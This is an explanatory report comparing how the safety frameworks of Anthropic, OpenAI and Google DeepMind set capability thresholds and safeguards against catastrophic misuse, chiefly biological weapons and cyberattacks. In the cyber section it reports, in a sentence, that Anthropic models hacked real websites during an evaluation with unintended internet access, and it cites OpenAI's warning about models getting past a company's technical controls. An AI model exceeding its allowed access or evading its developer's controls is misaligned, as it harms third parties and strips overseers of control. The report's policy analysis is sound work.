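# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to preventing catastrophic misuse of their AI models

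## What the three frameworks are and how their misuse rules work

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop some of the most capable AI models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. Each company publishes a document on what it will do when a model becomes able to help someone cause mass harm. The versions in force in December 2026 are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind applies to its models. The frameworks cover a narrow set of extreme dangers, such as biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, and leave lesser harms to other company rules. Parts of them deal with models that act against their developers' intentions or speed up AI research, while the misuse rules deal with people or groups who use a model, or a stolen copy of it, to do harm.

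The misuse rules in all three frameworks are conditional promises, which people in the field call if-then commitments. Each company describes a dangerous ability in advance and tests its new models for it. If a model has the ability, the company applies safeguards of a stated strength, and holds the model back if they are missing.

The design is attractive because developers don't have to agree on when the dangerous ability will arrive. A developer who thinks AI-assisted bioweapons are decades away can accept the same rule as one who expects them next year, since most of the burden comes only after a test comes back positive. But the design depends heavily on the tests. If a model has the ability and the tests miss it, the company can release it with ordinary safeguards without breaking any rule.

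### Origin, spread and current versions

In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, proposed that each developer publish a "responsible scaling policy". The policy would state what level of ability the developer could handle safely with its existing protections, and at what point it would have to stop until those protections improved. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and thanked METR for its help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes that first version as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

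OpenAI followed with a trial version of its own framework on 18 December 2023, describing it as a "living document" on how it would track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023). No model at the time was close to having the abilities in question. The company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it had wanted a guide for recognising progress and planning its response in advance. Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024.

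Four days later, sixteen companies, including all three developers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks of this kind, with thresholds for intolerable risk, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published a progress report on what it called its "voluntary commitments" from Seoul and the earlier summit at Bletchley.

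The companies also borrowed from one another. In an October 2024 note on its page of past versions (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic said it aimed to offer an example for others to draw on. OpenAI acknowledges that the two main internal reports in its process parallel Anthropic's, and Google lists both rivals' documents among its references.

All three frameworks were voluntary at first. Anthropic still calls its policy a "voluntary framework", although rules in California and the European Union now affect such documents. Each company can revise its own framework, and Anthropic has done so most often.

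| Company | Versions and dates | In force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 (19 Sept 2023); 2.0 (15 Oct 2024); 2.1 (31 Mar 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 Feb 2026); 3.1 (2 Apr 2026); 3.2 (29 Apr 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 July 2026) | 3.4 |
| OpenAI | Beta (18 Dec 2023); 2 (15 Apr 2025) | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 (17 May 2024); 2.0 (4 Feb 2025); 3.0 (22 Sept 2025); 3.1 (17 Apr 2026) | 3.1 |

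OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the oldest of the three texts, and part of it is out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in it that none of its models had reached Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, and that it expected to update the framework before one did. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical for cyberattacks, but it had not yet updated the framework. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had written only that it "will evolve our Preparedness Framework" to connect its safeguards across training and deployment. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but no third version had appeared by early December. OpenAI did publish a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, which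 explains how its practices fit new legal requirements. In that announcement OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, so the April 2025 text is still in force.

### The basic terms

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for each risk it tracks. High covers abilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical covers those that could create a qualitatively new one. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. Google builds its framework around the Critical Capability Level (CCL), the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm through a foreseeable path. In April 2026 it added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. Despite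 its name, a misuse CCL is closer in effect to OpenAI's High than to its Critical, because it calls for deployment safeguards only before external release. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for novel ones.

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with the model than with a stated baseline of other tools. If a chemistry graduate could already finish a task with textbooks and a search engine, a model that explains the same task gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. The amount of uplift therefore depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date has an advantage over a moving one because, if a company compared each model only with last year's, small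 improvements could add up to a large danger without any one of them counting as uplift.

*Deployment safeguards* stop or catch harmful use of a model through the company's own products. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs. They also watch accounts for abuse, ban offenders and check identities. Users sometimes get around these defences with a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets the model to give help it should refuse.

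None of that protects against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers, where the company's classifiers and bans don't apply, and can retrain it to stop refusing. *Weight security* means the measures against stealing or tampering with the weights. The companies often describe its strength on a scale from the research institute RAND, which runs from SL1 to SL5 according to the strongest attacker the measures should stop.

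*Residual risk* is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Google contrasts it with inherent risk, the risk the model would pose without them. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. For a biology-capable model, it might describe who is likely to attempt an attack and what help they would need, then present test results showing that they could not get that help from the model. The premises are explicit, so a reviewer can challenge each one separately. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose, and it can be small even when the total risk is large.

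### One model's path from training to release

Suppose each of the three companies is training the same new model, which will be able to coach someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon. Suppose each company also judges that this ability crosses its main threshold: non-novel weapons at Anthropic, High at OpenAI, and the CCL at Google DeepMind.

The misuse rules require fairly little during training. Google says it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development and on various checkpoints (saved intermediate states of the model). OpenAI selects a checkpoint for formal testing if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. It also commits to starting work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, and a High model needs security controls while still in development.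 The framework restricts training itself only at Critical, when OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, it paused the internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Anthropic sets no timetable for misuse tests during training. Its periodic Risk Reports, which are public assessments of the danger from its models, must cover an unreleased model only if the concern is misalignment or automated research.

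The next step is testing, for which OpenAI has the most explicit procedure. Staff set warning scores in advance, then run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. They report the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better tools and techniques may draw more out of the same model later.

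Google DeepMind carries out its full assessment before a model's first external release. It sets alert thresholds slightly below each CCL so that it gets a warning before a later version can cross the CCL between two rounds of testing. Later versions need a new assessment only if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier reasoning about risk. A small release to trusted testers may go ahead without one if the company accepts the residual risk.

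Anthropic names no tests or scores, saying it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It promises to publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, whether in a Risk Report or in a system card (the report that accompanies a new model).

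Once each company knows that its model is dangerous, the "then" half of the rule applies. At OpenAI, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could occur in the planned release, matches each with safeguards, presents evidence on how well these work, and estimates the residual risk. OpenAI can base its case on one or more of three claims: that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitors would catch them before the harm grew too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. Much of the material may already exist, since OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards.

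Google DeepMind builds safeguards and attacks them in repeated rounds, then assesses the remaining risk. It must also add a safety case, because the model has reached a CCL and not just a TCL. To protect the weights, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, which it first applied in May 2025. These include classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, bug bounties for people who report weaknesses, and controls on access to the weights.

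The three frameworks differ in who then makes the decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a person or committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the company's risk assessments and the plans that follow from them.

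The frameworks differ most in what they require if the safeguards are too weak. OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit not to release the model to the public until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, though both may take into account what rival models already offer. Neither has to stop training it, and Google says explicitly that its requirement for deployment safeguards does not apply to internal use. Anthropic has made no equivalent promise about this model since it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now commits to delay only in two scenarios that depend on what its competitors are doing, and both concern models able to automate AI research. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause. Its policy still requires it to keep the ASL-3 protections running, but not to hold this model back if they prove inadequate.

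Some duties continue after release. OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for deploying, along with information on the safeguards of any model above High. It must reassess if the safeguards seem to be failing, or if it changes the terms of access enough to make its reports out of date, for example by releasing the weights. Google DeepMind may revise its safety case as incident reports come in. It "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic issues Risk Reports every three to six months and covers the released model in the next one. In that report, it must analyse the residual risk, discuss whether the model has crossed a threshold, explain why the benefits justify the risk, and disclose any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it described in the previous report.

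## Which kinds of misuse count as catastrophic and which are left out

### How bad a harm has to be

All three frameworks are about extreme harm, but only OpenAI quantifies it. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

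Google defines its misuse CCLs by "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure for "severe scale", even in the glossary it added in April 2026. Nor does it give one for "significant", the word it uses for its lower thresholds, the TCLs. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a chemical attack that killed 300 people would count as severe or only as significant. It is also unclear how Google would treat many small attacks, because expected harm combines the size of a harm with its probability. If a model were expected to lead to a thousand extra attacks, each killing five people, the expected toll would be 5,000. Google's wording doesn't make clear whether that model would reach the CCL, given that no single attack would be large.

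In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause. Its examples are "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which suggests a higher bar than OpenAI's. Anthropic does not adopt any statutory definition in the footnote and leaves those to separate compliance documents. The policy comes closest to measuring severity in its threshold for novel weapons, which concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19.

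The statute it names is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which sets a much lower threshold than OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for that law, gives the threshold as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The chemical attack with 300 deaths would be well above the legal threshold but far below OpenAI's own. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion would be twenty times the legal threshold and at most a tenth of OpenAI's. OpenAI uses both standards and acknowledges that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law.

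The gap matters less in areas that a framework already covers. OpenAI uses its definition as one of several tests for choosing which areas of risk to cover, and an area passes that test if it has one plausible scenario of the required size. Safeguards that OpenAI builds against chemical weapons should also hinder an attacker who would have killed 300 people. The definition matters most for areas that never qualify, because they have no threshold for a model to cross.

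### How the companies choose their areas

OpenAI tracks an area of capability if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework from Meta. An example of such a risk is a model that can coach a person with basic laboratory training through making a known biological weapon.

- Plausible: there must be an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm. Here the model supplies practical knowledge that the person lacks, and the person then makes and uses the weapon.
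- Measurable: OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the danger. It can check, for instance, whether the model correctly solves the laboratory problems that would defeat a beginner.
- Severe: a plausible scenario must reach the company's bar, and an epidemic could kill thousands.
- Net new: the outcome must have been out of reach with older tools, such as those of 2021, "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Governments have made biological weapons before, but the criterion still holds if the model puts them within reach of a beginner.
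- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm must strike at once, or nobody must have a feasible way to remedy it. Nobody can recall a contagious disease after its release.

The last two criteria rule out much serious crime. Online fraud, for example, was a large business well before 2021. Its losses build up over months, and banks and police can recover some of the money, so AI could make fraud much worse without it becoming a tracked risk.

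OpenAI may place a danger that does not meet the criteria in a "Research Category" if it could still contribute to severe harm. The company then works on ways to understand and measure the danger, and shares summaries of its findings where feasible. It sets no High or Critical thresholds for these categories, so they have no equivalent of the if-then rule for tracked risks.

Google's staff identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the minimal set of abilities the model would need. For example, criminals attacking a power grid might have to find a weakness, break in, and stay hidden until they reach the controls. If they can already do everything except find the weakness, a model needs only that ability to make the attack possible. This method lets Google identify a dangerous model before it can carry out a whole attack by itself. But it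 only covers paths that someone has foreseen, and Google's published thresholds are too general to show which abilities its analysis picked out. The cyber CCL, for instance, requires "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" and lists no abilities.

Google also considered misuse by its own employees. It concluded that baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions deal with that risk at its current misuse thresholds, so it requires nothing further. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic asks for more than baseline controls only when models can automate AI research. It says developers should then show that even a malicious insider with the fullest access would get no significant help towards causing a catastrophe.

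Anthropic's policy has no selection test like OpenAI's. The company wants the policy to focus on its highest-priority catastrophic risks, and requires each Risk Report to explain the criteria for choosing them. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic said it focused on a small number of "particularly salient" risks. A short list lets the company analyse each risk in depth. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review of the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that concrete scenarios help, but worries that a company that picks three will neglect the rest.

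### Areas with and without thresholds

These methods produced three different lists. The table shows where each framework has a capability threshold for misuse.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons | High and Critical | One CCL and one TCL |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | None | None since April 2025; a Research Category | The same CCL and TCL as for chemical and biological weapons |
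| Cyberattacks | None | High and Critical | One CCL |
| Manipulation | None | None since April 2025; other policies apply | One exploratory CCL |

Chemical and biological weapons are the only area in which all three companies have thresholds. OpenAI's list has not changed since April 2025, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still assesses biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities.

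### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk to a Research Category in 2025, citing the difficulty of building a weapon and of measuring the risk. Basic information on weapon design is public, but a working weapon requires extensive, classified expertise, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment that are hard to get. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting, and promised to consult US national security officials on how to assess it. It did not argue that the danger was small, and wrote that its research would put nuclear risks first, as they are probably much more severe than radiological ones. In the meantime, it trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests whether they do.

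This reasoning is persuasive for nuclear weapons, because a company can't design a good test without seeing the classified material. It is less persuasive for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so need neither fissile material nor a secret design. OpenAI calls the two risks "related but distinct" and gives no separate reason for moving the radiological one, such as an argument that these weapons would kill too few people to meet OpenAI's threshold.

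Google puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in a single domain. In practice, its coverage of nuclear weapons may not go much further than OpenAI's, because its threshold concerns help to people with low to medium resources, who are among the least likely to obtain fissile material.

Anthropic also used to set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a group. In March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The thresholds in its current policy name only chemical and biological weapons.

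### Manipulation

OpenAI's first framework treated persuasion as a tracked risk, but the company removed it in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI still forbids the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations that use its models. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for showing where media came from. However, a high score on a persuasion test no longer means that OpenAI must add safeguards before it launches a model.

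OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its criteria but didn't say which ones. Severity is probably one of them, since a manipulated election could do immense damage without causing thousands of deaths or a measurable financial loss. Manipulation also tends to work slowly, which gives journalists, courts and rival campaigns time to respond.

Google weighed similar features but decided to include manipulation. In September 2025 it introduced a manipulation CCL for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. It acknowledges that the harm would come more slowly than in its other areas and that society can defend itself. Google treats these as reasons to avoid costly security for the model's weights, whereas OpenAI left the whole area out. But Google labels the threshold exploratory and warns that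 it may change substantially. The threshold also covers influence "over the course of interactions with the model", which fits a chatbot that manipulates one person through a long conversation better than a campaign that uses a model to write thousands of posts for strangers.

OpenAI brought manipulation back into its published rules in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists influence operations and election interference among the systemic risks the company must manage. The framework divides cyber and CBRN risk into three tiers of capability but sets none for manipulation, and OpenAI expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand. This position is reasonable for influence campaigns, because the damage depends on who sends the messages and how far they spread, and a test of the model alone can't measure either. But it means the company will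 learn of a dangerous increase in ability only once people are using the model.

### Anthropic's omission of cyberattacks

Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, pointed out that that version had none either and said only that cyber operations "require significant investigation". The current policy sets a minimum list of dangers for Risk Reports to cover, so Anthropic could add cyberattacks to a report without amending the policy. It did not include them among the core dangers in its August 2026 report, and Mowshowitz called the exclusion "odd, even now".

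The usual defence, which Mowshowitz says he understands, is that a cyberattack is not catastrophic enough by itself. Most victims lose money and time but eventually restore their systems and fix the flaw. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and very few cyberattacks would come close. Google recommends only moderate security for the weights of a model at its cyber CCL, partly for the similar reason that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft. Anthropic's Usage Policy also covers some harms that its framework leaves out.

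Mowshowitz replies that, whatever the merits of that argument, a company has to deal with cyber risk in practice. OpenAI makes a fuller case in its framework, warning that a model able to find and exploit flaws in all software could let one person or group cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. It adds that a model able to get past the company's own technical controls might leave it unable to track or reduce other risks. The usual defence is hard to apply to this second point, because the cyberattack itself doesn't have to kill anyone. Someone who uses an AI model to steal the weights of a biology-capable one has committed a cybercrime, and the catastrophe may come later, from the stolen model.

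AI models also already have some of these abilities. By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's models have some of the same skills. According to Mowshowitz, they hacked real websites on three occasions during an evaluation that had unintended access to the internet. These accidental hacks were far from catastrophic, but a person who wanted to attack real targets could use the same skills.

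The defence was therefore more convincing in 2024 than it is now. It still works for ordinary cybercrime, but not for a model that can attack many critical systems at once. Such a model could plausibly destabilise global systems in Anthropic's sense.

Anthropic's recommendations cover cyberattacks indirectly. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic wants developers to show that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm of any kind. But a model could become a very capable hacker well before it can replace Anthropic's researchers. If OpenAI finds that a model has reached High or Critical capability for cyberattacks, the company takes on specific duties. A model with the same capability would cross no threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so any extra safeguards would have to come from Anthropic's other rules or from a decision made at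 the time.

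## What level of help with chemical and biological weapons triggers safeguards

All three companies call for safeguards when a model could help people with modest training or resources carry out a chemical or biological attack. Anthropic and OpenAI also each have a higher threshold, mainly for new kinds of weapon. Google DeepMind has no higher threshold, but it has a lower one, the TCL, for attacks that would do less damage. The table gives each company's wording as of December 2026.

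| Threshold | Who gets help | With what | How much help | Compared with | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Known chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace a world-leading specialist from design to deployment | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
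| OpenAI High | People with a basic background in a relevant field | Known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create the threat | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | More frequent terrorist attacks, with a risk of severe harm |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Novel threats, or regulated biological ones if the model works alone | Enable the expert, or complete the whole process | Not stated | Possibly millions of deaths |
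| Google TCL | Actors with low to medium resources | Any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Uplift that creates a "material risk" of attacks | A world without generative AI | "Significant but not severe" |
| Google CCL | Actors with low to medium resources | Any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Uplift that adds to expected harm | A world without generative AI | "Severe scale" |

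### Who gets the help, and with what

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold describe nearly the same person. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. OpenAI describes a "novice" who has some background in a relevant technical field. A physics graduate clearly fits Anthropic's description but may not fit OpenAI's, because physics may not count as a relevant field.

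The companies focus on this group because it is large. Anthropic said in its 2025 explanation of an earlier version of CB-1 that such help could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage. It also saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. OpenAI similarly expects a model at High to make attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent.

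Anthropic's threshold covers people who make or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it, while OpenAI's covers only creating one. A model that could explain how to produce an agent but not how to release it would meet OpenAI's description but might not meet Anthropic's.

Google sorts attackers by their resources instead of their education. It doesn't say how much money or equipment counts as "medium" resources, or where it would put a trained virologist who works alone on a small budget. It also doesn't distinguish between known and novel weapons. Its staff measure the help a model gives in "reference scenarios", which are presumably example attacks worked out in advance. Google doesn't publish these scenarios, and detailed versions could help an attacker.

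A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as one comparable to the most serious class of biological agents listed by the CDC, the US public health agency. Agents in that class spread easily and kill a large share of the people they infect. A model also reaches the threshold if it can use connected laboratory equipment to complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement. In that case, known agents also count if they are already regulated, because the attacker would no longer need any skill.

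OpenAI promises safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. This is a sensible use of limited testing time, although it could miss a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology.

### Google DeepMind's lower threshold

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the previous version of Google's framework. Google later added a note to the post saying that TCLs would help it spot less extreme risks sooner. Before Google added the TCL, a model that made small poison attacks easier, but not mass-casualty ones, would not have crossed any threshold in the framework.

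Such a model now needs deployment safeguards and a review of the residual risk before external release, as a model at the CCL does, but it does not need a safety case. Google also does not recommend a particular level of security for its weights.

A TCL is separate from an alert threshold, which is Google's early warning that a model is approaching a CCL. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the duties attached to a TCL apply once a model reaches it, even if the model is still far from the CCL. The analysis calls this good practice and suggests that other companies consider something similar.

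It also criticises Google for not explaining how "severe" harm differs from "significant" harm. The two definitions cover the same attackers and types of attack, so whether Google has to write a safety case depends largely on those two undefined words.

### Why the baseline matters

Because uplift is always relative to a baseline, a company can change the result without changing the model, simply by choosing a different comparison.

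Suppose a science graduate who seriously tries to make a known weapon has a 1% chance of success with 2021 tools. A company releases a model in 2026 that raises the chance to 10%. Rival models are also improving, so a graduate's chance with the best other tools rises each year. The table shows what happens if the company tests its unchanged model three years in a row. All the figures are invented.

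| Year of test | Chance with the model | Uplift over 2021 tools | Chance with the best other tools a year earlier | Uplift over those tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 9 points | 5% | 5 points |
| 2027 | 10% | 9 points | 8% | 2 points |
| 2028 | 10% | 9 points | 10% | 0 points |

With the moving baseline, the model looks harmless by 2028, even though a graduate who uses it is still ten times as likely to succeed as one with 2021 tools. The world is also more dangerous than in 2026, because several products now offer the same help. With the fixed baseline, the company gets the same answer every year.

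OpenAI assumes that the novice has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, which makes uplift somewhat harder to establish. A real novice might lack a journal subscription or a specialist database, but OpenAI does not count a model's help as uplift if it only makes up for that.

Google's baseline, which applies to all its misuse thresholds, probably has nearly the same effect as OpenAI's, since the generative models available in 2021 were weak. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is later, so help that 2023 models could already give a weapons team doesn't count. This probably makes little difference at such a high threshold, because no 2023 model came close to replacing a world-leading weapons specialist.

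Anthropic's current policy does not state a baseline for CB-1, though an earlier version had a detailed one. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes an appendix to the October 2024 policy that compared full access to the model with "2023-level online resources". The attacker in that comparison had funding and up to a year, but started without specialised expertise.

So far this omission has had little practical effect. As *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) notes, Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached CB-1. The omission would matter if Anthropic argued that a model was no longer above the threshold because other tools had caught up, since the current wording of CB-1 does not rule that argument out.

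Fixed baselines have drawbacks too. They become harder to reproduce as AI spreads into search engines and other research tools, because testers have to keep the comparison group from using any of it. They also stop distinguishing between models once every new model far exceeds the baseline. A company may then want to know how much its own model adds to the existing danger. OpenAI and Google make that comparison only when they judge the remaining risk.

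### How Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons

Several Claude models have already reached CB-1, so Anthropic's harder judgments are now about CB-2. The company has changed the wording of this higher threshold twice since introducing it.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold called CBRN-4 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, which it assumed already had expert teams. The help could be a new weapon design, a large speed-up of existing processes, or a dramatic reduction in technical barriers. Anthropic set no minimum scale of harm. It expected the threshold to require ASL-4, a stronger set of safeguards that it had not yet defined.

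Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite replaced state programmes with threat actors in general, giving "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example. Anthropic kept the broad test of whether the model could "significantly help" such actors, but added a requirement that the weapon could cause harms "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". It also stopped mentioning ASL-4. At this threshold, it now promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

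In May 2026 Anthropic replaced the broad test with a specific one. A model now crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. This team would normally have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to do all the work from designing an agent to spreading it. The model reaches CB-2 if the team could do the same work with the model instead, and the resulting weapon could cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

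The test focuses on top specialists because a rich extremist group can buy equipment and hire capable graduates, but will struggle to recruit a top specialist, since there are few of them and most would refuse. A model that supplied the missing expertise could allow a project to succeed that would otherwise fail. The test is easier to apply than "significantly help" because assessors can list what the specialist would contribute and check whether the model can do each part.

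However, the current wording leaves out some help that the threshold on state programmes covered. A state that already employs the right specialists doesn't need a model to replace them, but it might use one to finish in two years instead of four. Anthropic would have counted a substantial speed-up of this kind under the 2025 wording, but it doesn't count now because the model hasn't replaced anyone. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a model released in the same month as the revision, Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the model might accelerate weapons development by people with existing expertise, which would have been a central question under the 2025 threshold.

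In the same system card, Anthropic describes the May change as a "clarification" of what it had always meant. It says its past arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that the model had not crossed the new one. In the policy's list of changes, Anthropic instead says that it "revises" the threshold to follow the threat more closely.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in his review *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and says this weakens the policy. He objects that lacking a top specialist is only one of many barriers to a novel weapon. Because these barriers act as layers of defence, a model that lowered several of them would make an attack more likely even if it couldn't replace a specialist. He also expects that a well-funded state would have some chance of success with second-tier virologists. Another review, *Construct validity of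 Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), agrees that Anthropic raised the bar. It adds that a finding that Opus 4.8 falls short of the new threshold doesn't show whether it reached the old one.

Anthropic's argument doesn't show that the change was only a clarification. Every model below the old threshold would also be below the new one, as Anthropic says, even if the new threshold were higher. Anthropic would also have to show that any model above the old threshold is above the new one.

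Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, suggests that this may not be true. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but also thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is very close to the help described in the February wording. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the earlier threshold, because the weapon would also have had to be far worse than COVID-19.

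The critics are therefore right that Anthropic raised the amount of help a model must give, but "strictly harder" is a slight overstatement, because Anthropic also lowered the required scale of harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it. A model that could replace a specialist on a weapon as bad as COVID-19, but no worse, would cross the new threshold and not the old one. Such a model is probably much less common than one that gives experts substantial help without replacing any of them, so the revised threshold is likely to be harder to reach in practice.

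The change has affected the formal findings more than the safeguards. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) points out that Anthropic introduced protections against both known and novel weapons for the Mythos 5 generation, even though it found that only CB-1 applied. The article proposes keeping both thresholds and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Anthropic could then recognise the partial help that Mowshowitz worries about, and would have a stated reason for precautions it now takes at its own discretion.

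### One model under all three frameworks

Imagine a hypothetical model that is good at teaching but poor at original research. It raises a science graduate's chance of making and releasing a known biological agent from 1% to 10%, and the agent could kill several thousand people. It gives no useful help to experts trying to develop new agents.

Under OpenAI's framework, the model reaches High. The graduate counts as a novice, the agent is known, and the model gives much more help than the tools of 2021. The model doesn't reach Critical, because it can't help an expert with a new threat. It would reach Critical, even without new knowledge of weapons, if someone connected it to an automated laboratory and it could produce a regulated biological agent by itself.

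The model reaches Anthropic's CB-1, assuming that an attack that kills several thousand people counts as catastrophic. It does not reach CB-2, because it can't replace a specialist. It probably reaches Google's CCL, because a graduate working alone has few resources and thousands of deaths would presumably count as severe. Google's staff don't have to consider whether the model can help with novel weapons.

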